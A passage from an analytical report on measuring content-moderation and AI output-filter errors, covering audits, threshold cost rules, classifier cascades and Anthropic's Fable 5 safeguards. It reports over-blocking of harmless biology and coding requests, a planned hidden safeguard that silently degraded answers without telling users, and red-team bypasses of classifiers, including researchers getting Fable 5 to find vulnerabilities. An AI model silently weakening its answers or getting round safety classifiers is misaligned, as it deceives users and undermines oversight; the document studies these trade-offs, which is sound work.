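known errors = wrong removals × share of them appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

If users appeal half of all wrong removals and 80% of those appeals succeed, 12,000 successful appeals imply 30,000 wrong removals, or 3% of all removals. If users appeal only a tenth of wrong removals, the same 12,000 successful appeals imply 150,000, or 15%.

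Sometimes users can't appeal at all. The digital rights group EFF noted that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter of 2020, when its owner, Meta, had severely limited the process during the pandemic. Anyone who estimated errors from appeals would have found none for that quarter. Counting restored posts as errors can also make the estimate too high, since Meta sometimes restores a post because circumstances have changed.

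Meta used restorations as its main indicator of accuracy in the 2025 report. For Facebook and Instagram combined, it later restored 4.1% of what its automated systems had acted on, a figure it calls the "automation overturn rate". But the rates for ordinary Facebook content ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Since all of these are above 4.1%, the combined rate must include other kinds of action that were reversed less often. Meta describes the measure as approximate.

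Independent appeals have the same selection problem, because they include only cases that users cared enough to pursue. Appeals Centre Europe, which is certified under the DSA to review platforms' decisions, covers a year of disputes in its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 removals it could examine. Across all kinds of dispute, it overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed. In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the user won by default. Counting those would raise the overall rate to 88%.

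### How a random audit works

A random audit avoids the selection problem because the platform, not the user, chooses which removals to check, and does so by chance:

1. List every removal in the period, including those that users can't appeal.
2. Draw a random sample and mix in some posts that the filter left up.
3. Hide the filter's decision and any appeal, so that reviewers can't simply agree with them.
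4. Have two people label each post separately under the written policy, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
5. Calculate the share of sampled removals that reviewers judged harmless.

If reviewers find 100 harmless posts in a sample of 1,000 removals, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 12%. For the platform with a million removals, that means 80,000 to 120,000 wrong removals, compared with the 12,000 known from appeals. A sample of 1,000 would estimate the error rate just as precisely for a billion removals.

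The second label matters most when wrong removals are rare. If 2% of removals are wrong and each reviewer mislabels 5% of posts, a single reviewer would judge 6.8% of the removals wrong, more than three times the true figure. With two reviewers and a third to break ties, the estimate falls to 2.7% if their mistakes are independent. When the policy is ambiguous, reviewers may all misread it the same way, and extra labels help less.

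In 2019, independent experts urged Facebook to publish precision and recall. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that they advised against using appeal reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. In December 2025, Meta began publishing global precision figures, which cover most enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram. *Precision* (Meta, 2025) explains that reviewers label samples of content the company has acted on, in multiple languages, sometimes with a second reviewer and a tiebreaker. But if reviewers see only removed posts, they know Meta's systems judged every one a violation, which may make them more likely to agree.

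According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Meta says these mistakes affected less than 0.1% of all content produced.

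The audit suggests that appeals reveal only a minority of errors. Facebook reversed 3.3% of its EU removals after complaints, while the global audit found that nearly 10% of removals were wrong. The figures cover different places and periods, so the comparison is rough.

Outsiders still have to trust Meta's samples and labels. Article 37 of the DSA requires independent audits, which Zornetta (2026) considers one of the Act's most significant responses to unverifiable figures. But Davy finds that the early audits barely address how to measure whether moderation works.

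### YouTube's heavier use of automation in 2020

When a company makes its filter stricter or looser, outsiders can compare the results before and after. YouTube made its filter stricter in spring 2020, when the pandemic left it with fewer human reviewers. It chose to rely more on automation and accept that it would remove too much.

The table combines removals from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, appeals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and success rates from YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*.

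| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,500 | 161,000 |
| Share of removals reinstated | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube reinstated about four times as many videos as before, because the success rate of appeals doubled and the number of appeals nearly doubled. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) incorrectly reported that the amount of reinstated content had doubled.

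The share of removals reinstated also doubled, which suggests that removals became less accurate, though by how much is uncertain. The true increase in errors may have been larger, because YouTube stopped issuing strikes (penalties against an account) for most videos removed without human review, which gave their owners less reason to appeal. The mix of uploads may also have changed during lockdown. These figures don't measure how much more harmful material YouTube caught, so they don't show whether its choice was worthwhile.

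### Meta's narrower enforcement since 2025

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded action against large spam attacks. In January 2025, Meta turned off the automated systems that made too many mistakes and began requiring more confidence before removing a post. For less severe violations, it relied more on users to report posts.

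Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By the second quarter, they had fallen by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A company can make fewer wrong removals without becoming more accurate, because removing half as many posts with the same precision also halves the mistakes. eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Part of the drop in Meta's takedown errors therefore probably came from removing less.

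Precision seems to have improved as well. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. The size of the gain is uncertain because the earlier estimate excluded spam attacks.

Averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, but the rate of mistakes was otherwise steady that quarter.

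To estimate missed harm, Meta samples what people see and calculates prevalence, the share of content views that involve a violation. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change. Violent and graphic content rose more:

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
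|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First, 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth, 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to tell how much of the rise was real. The early increase is better evidence that reducing mistakes let more violations through, because Meta partly attributed it to that work. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta used large language models to find posts that its other systems had missed. A company can therefore sometimes catch more violations without returning to its older, broader filters.

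Meta's rules also changed in January 2025. The digital rights group SMEX argues that the company's figures probably don't reflect what is on its platforms, because the changes affected how it assesses violations such as hate speech. If a company stops counting some posts as violations, its counts of wrong removals and missed harm can both change while the posts stay the same. Re-labelling a sample of old posts under the new rules would show how much of the difference comes from the rules. Meta has also started to use AI to measure prevalence, which could make new figures even harder to compare with earlier ones. If the measuring model resembles the filter, it may miss the same posts.

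### What carries over to AI output filters

An operator can apply the random audit to an output filter with almost no changes, as long as reviewers don't see the filter's scores. Meta also tests new automation before letting it remove anything, by recording what the automation would have done and having people check the results. Operators can run the same kind of trial with the detect mode in Amazon's filtering service.

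Meta's precision of about 90% is a poor target for an output filter because harmful exchanges may be much rarer on a chatbot than violations are on Facebook.

Appeals are also much less informative for chatbots. People whose posts are removed know what they wrote and can get the posts back by appealing. A chatbot user may never have seen the blocked answer, seldom has a way to appeal, and can often get help sooner by rewording the question. A small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that a filter works well. A feedback button would help an operator find examples of errors, but the number of errors reported would be no better a measure of the error rate than the 1.2% in the earlier example.

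Outsiders also have less data on chatbot guardrails than on platform moderation. Trujillo and colleagues could compare the platforms' reports with 630 million public statements of reasons, but blocked chatbot answers seldom leave any public record.

Even the operator may lack the full text it needs for an audit. A removed post still exists in full, but a filter that stops an answer partway leaves only a fragment. The operator can have the model answer again with the filter off, out of users' sight, but the new answer may differ from the one that was flagged. To audit a leak filter, reviewers need the unredacted text, so the operator has to store the passwords and personal data the filter was meant to protect. Storing only a small random sample, and deleting it once reviewers have labelled it, limits that risk.

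## Setting the threshold and narrowing the filter

An operator who has audited a filter knows roughly how many harmless exchanges it stops. To judge whether that is too many, the operator has to weigh those mistakes against the harm the filter prevents. Moving the threshold to stop fewer harmless exchanges also lets more harmful ones through, and moving it the other way does the reverse, but improving the filter can reduce both kinds of mistake.

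### The cost rule

Suppose a filter estimates that an exchange has probability *p* of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. The best decision follows in three steps:

1. Flagging the exchange is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × C_FP.
2. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of letting it through is *p* × C_FN.
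3. The filter should flag the exchange when letting it through has the higher expected cost, which means when *p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP.

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the operator doesn't have to put a monetary value on either. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In email, a wrong flag is usually worse than missed spam. Bursztein explains that Gmail's users don't want to lose an important message but will spend a second or two deleting spam. If losing a good message is ten times as bad as letting spam through, the filter should act only when the probability of spam is above 91%.

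For dangerous content, a miss is worse than a wrong flag. If it is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Of every 1,000 exchanges right at that threshold, about 999 are harmless, and the filter should still stop them all. A list of harmless requests that a filter blocked is therefore not proof that its threshold is wrong.

The table applies the rule to a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, sorted by their estimated chance of harm. The numbers are invented.

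| Chance of harm | Exchanges | Harmful ones | Wrong flags for each harmful exchange caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.7 |
| About 2% | 900 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.2% | 7,500 | 15 | 499 |
| 0.0005% | 991,500 | 5 | About 198,000 |

With a threshold of 0.1%, the filter flags everything in the top three rows. It catches 95 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags about 8,400 harmless ones, a precision of 1.1%. Flagging the 0.2% group is worthwhile because 499 wrong flags do less harm than one miss, but the last group should be left unflagged even though it contains five harmful exchanges.

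Catching the last few harmful exchanges usually adds the most false positives per catch. In a hypothetical example from Bursztein, cutting the false-negative rate from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the false-positive rate from 0.3% to 0.42%, but a further cut to 0.1% raises it to 2%. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the first cut adds about 12,000 false positives for each extra harmful exchange caught, and the second adds about 158,000.

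The harm from errors also depends on what the filter does with the requests it flags. Sending a harmless request to a weaker model usually hurts the user less than refusing it, so a lower threshold can be reasonable for a filter with a fallback, even though it produces more wrong flags.

### Working within a false-positive budget

Many developers set the threshold by deciding what share of harmless traffic they are willing to disrupt, then catching as much harm as they can within that limit. This lets them avoid estimating how bad a miss would be. To compare classifier designs, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then measured how well each design resisted attack. If the refusal rates had differed, a design could have looked stronger just by blocking more.

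A budget still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a wrong flag. In the table above, a budget of 0.1% allows about 1,000 wrong flags. The filter can flag the first two groups, which produce 920 wrong flags, but almost none of the third. It catches 80 harmful exchanges instead of 95. An operator who accepts this result is treating a miss as at least 44 times as bad as a wrong flag but no more than 499 times as bad. Working out this range is a useful check because an operator may have agreed to a budget without realizing that they disagree with the judgment it implies.

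The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after a flag. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. A filter that blocked answers with the same false-positive rate would disrupt about 10,000 of every million harmless exchanges. In this system, a flag comes after the answer and carries a priority score for human review, so a false positive affects the user much less. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which may have missed some harm.

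A budget is practical because the operator can set it using harmless traffic alone, but it doesn't adjust when the amount of harm changes. If attackers arrive and harmful exchanges become ten times as common, the filter catches about ten times as many of them for each wrong flag. Under the cost rule, the operator should then flag more, but a fixed budget leaves the threshold unchanged.

### Why the scores need calibrating

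The cost rule works only if the filter's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often exchanges are actually harmful. For example, about one in 1,000 exchanges that score 0.1% should be harmful.

Classifiers often fail this test because developers train them on a much higher share of harmful examples than live traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples are harmful and the classifier scores an exchange at 91%, or odds of about 10 to 1 that it is harmful. That score assumes even odds before the classifier reads the text. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful in live traffic, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these by 10 gives odds of about 1 to 1,000, so the real probability of harm is about 0.1%. An operator who took the scores literally and set the threshold at 0.1% would stop exchanges with as little as a one-in-ten-million chance of being harmful.

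This correction assumes that the training examples otherwise resemble live traffic, and checking this takes a lot of labelling. If reviewers label 3,000 exchanges with scores near 0.1% and find the expected three harmful ones, the true rate could still be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.29%. Setting a very low threshold therefore means relying heavily on the classifier's estimates.

To set a threshold from a false-positive budget, the operator has to know what share of harmless live traffic falls above each score. The scores don't have to be calibrated as probabilities. In a sample of 10,000 harmless exchanges, a budget of 0.1% puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. With only ten exchanges above the threshold, the true false-positive rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The operator has to reset the threshold on new data whenever the classifier or the traffic changes.

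If several filters share one budget, their scores have to be comparable. A score of 90% from a biology filter might mean a one-in-100 chance of harm, while the same score from a cybersecurity filter might mean a one-in-10,000 chance. Giving both filters the same threshold would waste much of the budget on the cybersecurity filter's lowest-scoring flags.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. Part of this band exists because a miss could do enough harm to justify a very low threshold. The rest allows for errors in the classifiers' scores, especially errors that attackers cause deliberately. If disguising a request can make the odds of harm look ten times lower, a filter meant to block requests at 0.1% has to block them at about 0.01% to catch the disguised ones. Anthropic argues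 along similar lines, without numbers, that the bypasses reported for Fable 5 by the end of June were minor because they let through requests that were ambiguous or within the margin, but not the core harmful requests that the margin protects against.

The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any of Anthropic's earlier models, whose biology filters covered a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell assembly of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed specialized protein models without specific training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

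When Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, its filter covered almost all of biology. A narrower filter would have taken more research, and Anthropic estimated that waiting for it would delay the general release by weeks or months. The broad filter let people with no interest in biology use the model in the meantime.

The cybersecurity margin grew after the launch. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic suspended both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging more often than before.

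Those extra wrong flags probably prevented little misuse. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker blocked by Fable 5 could have used any of them. But the episode had taken the product off the market for more than two weeks, so the consequences of a miss for the developer can go far beyond the harm a user does with the answer.

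### The argument from catastrophic misuse

Anthropic's main argument for the wide biology margin is that misuse could be catastrophic, while a false positive sends the user to a capable but weaker model. Suppose a filter blocks 100 million harmless biology requests for every one that would contribute to an attack, and each wrong block costs the user the equivalent of 10 cents. The wrong blocks would cost $10 million in total, far less than a serious biological attack, so the filter would be worth having even though almost everything it blocks is harmless.

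Two changes to the assumptions weaken that conclusion considerably. If each wrong block costs $10 of a scientist's time, wrong blocks cost $1 billion in total. If the attacker would also have found the same help elsewhere 99 times out of 100, the filter prevents only one in 100 of the attacks it appears to stop, and an attack would have to cost $100 billion to justify the filter. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and a high enough estimate of the attack's cost would justify a filter of any breadth.

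The objection that people can get the same help elsewhere is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Weaker models matched Fable 5 on the task Amazon reported, but Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Outsiders can't easily check that finding, because publishing the details of such tests would be dangerous.

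A false positive may also do more harm than the argument assumes, because the same knowledge is used in medicine. Growing a pathogen is a step in making a live vaccine, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own protein designers' work about tenfold. Losing that help costs a drug researcher much more than 10 cents. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task, so even ordinary users sometimes lost more than a better answer.

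Blocked users may also leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers. If people with harmful aims also switch to a less protected model, the filter's log will show fewer attempts at misuse even though harm hasn't fallen.

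The record of actual misuse is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only one that used Fable or Mythos-class models was an attempt to copy a model's capabilities. That could mean the safeguards worked, attackers found cheaper models good enough, or Fable 5 hadn't been available for long. The report also covers only cases that Anthropic caught and chose to publish, so it provides little evidence about what the company missed.

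Anthropic's case is most persuasive when the alternative is no release at all. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 in June got roughly what she would have had if Fable 5 had stayed unreleased, apart from the interruptions. This supports a wide margin at launch. Once a narrower filter becomes feasible, it is fairer to compare broad blocking with that filter, and Anthropic needs to justify each further month of broad blocking.

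### Reducing both kinds of error

Better training and more context can improve a classifier's ability to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones, which changing its threshold can't do. The history of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is the best-documented example of this kind of improvement.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a written "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to generate large numbers of artificial requests and answers, which Anthropic translates into other languages and rewrites in the style of known attacks. The classifiers train on these examples and, to help prevent false positives, on a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor.

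An early prototype of the classifiers resisted attack well but refused too many harmless requests. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that an improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 2026 version's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the earlier version's 0.38%. The real improvement could be larger or smaller, because the earlier figure came from a sample of only 5,000 conversations, where 0.38% is 19 conversations, and the increase in refusals wasn't statistically significant. The two versions were also measured on traffic from different models and periods.

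One major change was replacing the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. The old output classifier could miss a harmful answer that looked benign on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for ways to bypass each design. The table counts the serious bypasses, meaning those that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

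| Design | Limit on wrong flags | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% of WildChat | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.1% of WildChat | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% of WildChat for the second stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.05% of live traffic flagged | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

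Both error rates appear to have fallen, but the evidence on missed harm is weaker than the number of attempts suggests. If the first design's rate still applied, testers would find about 3.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Experts working outside the paid program later found methods that bypassed the two-stage cascade across the full set of questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

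### How a cascade saves money

The exchange classifier, which reads both sides of every exchange, needed about 50% more computing than the system it replaced. A cascade reduces the computing needed by sending only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. In 2018, Bursztein recommended human review for uncertain, high-stakes cases, and a cascade applies the same idea with a second model instead of a person.

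If the first check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is:

cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger second classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, less than half of what sending everything to the second classifier would use. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total because it reads everything, so further savings had to come from reducing its compute.

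The final system does this with the probe, which takes almost no extra compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. If 5.5% of traffic goes on to a second stage that uses as much compute as before, the average falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, nearly an eightfold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues report using eight times less compute than the earlier cascade and over forty times less than the single exchange classifier. The whole system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Some of the savings came from an updated second-stage classifier, which alone had cut compute threefold.

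A cascade also allows a looser threshold at the first stage. In their early cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of examples from their own attack tests and applied the 0.1% budget only to the second classifier. In the final system, the probe and the stronger classifier tend to detect different things, so combining their scores produces fewer mistakes than using either score alone.

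The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so an operator should audit a sample of the others to find any that the first stage missed. Most companies that build on another developer's model can't read its internal activity, so they would need a small text classifier as the first stage, and their costs would be closer to the 0.43 than the 0.055.

### Rewriting the biology rules

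In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the Fable 5 biology filter by changing what it taught the classifier to block. It describes the work in this order:

1. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules.
3. Anthropic produced new training data based on them.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
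5. It checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful content and dual-use research while letting more harmless requests through.

The change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This should mostly help people asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and health workers should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so the filter remained a barrier to professional biologists and drug developers, who have to apply for special access.

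The 85% figure covers only biology-related fallbacks, so the drop in total fallbacks depends on how many biology caused before the change. If it caused 60% of them, the total fell by about half, compared with 17% if it caused 20%. Anthropic's August announcement applies the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, but its *Made with Fable 5.1* limits it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is right, a researcher could learn almost nothing from the figure about her own chance of being blocked.

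The announcement gives no recall figure, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification rather than from blocking less. Suppose the old filter flagged 9,000 of 10,000 biology requests, including all 20 harmful ones. An 85% cut leaves 1,350 flags, which could include all 20 harmful requests or only 12. Anthropic's illustration shows the filter's boundary moving toward the harmful side, which means a smaller safety margin as well as a more accurate classifier.

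Anthropic could settle the question by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publishing both recall figures. The test would have to be large, because even if the new classifier caught all of 300 harmful requests, it could still be missing up to 1.2% of similar requests.

### Narrower cybersecurity filters in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. It still may not write exploits or look for flaws in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to search compiled programs because they often lack the source code.

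Anthropic also told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, including correct blocks. If both figures come from the same traffic, either nearly all of the old interventions were false positives or correct blocks fell by a similar proportion. The policy change could explain such a fall in correct blocks.

This time Anthropic did publish a test of recall. Its system card shows Fable 5.1's classifiers getting the maximum score on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. The result is reassuring about obvious cases, but a perfect score can't show how much margin for error the filter has or whether a newer version is slightly worse.

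To test the filters on harmless requests, the company sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A low block rate doesn't always mean a better filter, since Sonnet 5's safeguards also failed to stop some of the searches for flaws in compiled programs that they should have blocked.

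Anthropic attributes the remaining gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at cybersecurity. This is consistent with the cost rule, since a miss is more harmful when the model is more capable, so the threshold should be lower even if the classifier is just as good. A developer therefore has to keep improving its classifiers to stop false positives from rising as its models advance.

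Fable 5.2 has continued the trend since November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable keeps strong safeguards in both fields, while approved organizations can apply to use Mythos. Pogorelec reported further cuts of 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these cuts applied to comparable traffic, cybersecurity interventions would now be about 84% below those of the earlier Fable 5 filter, and biology fallbacks about 91% below their level before the August rewrite. These totals are rough because Anthropic measured the successive cuts on different products and changed its cybersecurity policy during that period.

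## Deciding what the user receives when a filter fires

The threshold determines how many harmless exchanges a filter stops, and the filter's action determines what each of those mistakes costs.

### What one wrong flag costs

The table compares six actions. Silent degradation means giving a worse answer because a filter fired, without telling the user.

| Action | What the user receives | Cost of one wrong flag | Can the user tell? |
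|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A prepared message | The whole answer, plus the time to reword the request or go elsewhere | Yes |
| Mask a span | An answer with a gap or label | The hidden detail, which may be the only part the user needed | Usually |
| Cut the answer short | A fragment | Everything after the cut, including any warnings | Usually, though it can look like a network fault |
| Pause for review | The full answer, later | The wait | Yes |
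| Fall back to a weaker model | A complete answer | The difference in quality | Only with a notice |
| Degrade silently | A worse answer that looks normal | The difference in quality, plus any work built on the faults | No |

The least harmful action depends on the request. Falling back to a weaker model does almost no harm when that model can answer just as well, but it fails a drug designer who needed the stronger one. Masking a phone number leaves most emails usable but makes the answer to "What is the clinic's number?" useless. A one-minute pause that hardly matters to someone drafting a report matters a great deal to a parent whose child has swallowed tablets.

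Fallback and silent degradation can give the user exactly the same answer, but only fallback tells the user about the switch, which can greatly reduce the time lost to a wrong flag. As an invented example, suppose that for 20% of wrongly flagged requests, the weaker model gives a wrong answer where the stronger model would have given a right one. A user who knows about the switch checks the answer and fixes the fault in 10 minutes, so she loses an average of 2 minutes per wrong flag. Without the notice, she spends three hours looking for the fault in her own work, and the average rises to 36 minutes.

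Silent degradation also produces few complaints, so an operator who relies on complaints to compare actions may think it is the least harmful one and set the threshold too low.

### Delay or retraction in streamed answers

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. The operator has to choose between making users wait for the filter and showing them text that the filter may later reject. Suppose an answer has 600 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second:

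- If the product holds back the whole answer until the filter has checked it, the user waits 12 seconds plus the time for the check, but never sees rejected text.
- If the product releases the answer in checked batches of 50 tokens, the first words appear after about a second. But if the filter fires on the ninth batch, the user has already seen 400 tokens.

A faster filter doesn't remove this conflict, because the meaning of a passage can depend on what follows it. A list of chemicals may look like a shopping list until the answer explains how to combine them. Some leak filters have an easier task. One that catches 16-digit card numbers only has to hold back a run of digits until it is clear whether they form a card number.

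When a filter fires after part of an answer has appeared, the product can leave that part on the screen or erase it. If the flag is wrong, leaving the text preserves more of the answer, but the incomplete answer may mislead. For example, advice about a medicine could give the usual dose and stop before listing who shouldn't take it. Erasing the text avoids that risk but takes away harmless text that the user was reading. If the flag is right, erasing does little to stop someone who has already copied the text.

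Programs that receive a stream face the same problem. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for programmers, warns that organizations with an agreement that OpenAI will not retain their data may get an error in the middle of a streamed answer. Their programs need to treat the text received so far as incomplete, or they might save half a document or run half a script.

An operator can reduce the average delay by streaming answers and pausing only the suspicious ones. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage sent 5.5% of exchanges on to the next stage. If each of those paused for 10 seconds, the average delay over all exchanges would be 0.55 seconds. People who often ask about sensitive subjects would still wait far longer on average.

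### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic planned for one of Fable 5's safeguards to degrade responses, without telling the user, when requests concerned building frontier language models. The fallback for biology and cybersecurity requests, by contrast, was visible. Anthropic described the silent safeguard in the system card, its public safety document for the model.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original passage. Fable 5 would continue to answer these requests itself, and Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as:

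- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model reads
- steering vectors, which add numbers to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behavior by training a small number of its parameters.

The card's examples of affected work included pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would also hold back those most willing to break them.

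Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its original wording, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also included an estimate that the effects would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. If they sent ten times the average, about 3% would have. Both figures include the requests that Anthropic meant to catch, so neither is a false-positive rate.

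Criticism began within hours of the model's release. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports objections from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Lambert called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

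Anthropic soon reversed the policy and apologized, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and that programs using the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 to describe the change.

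### Arguments for and against hiding a safeguard

Anthropic justified the hidden version by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, it said, letting the company release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

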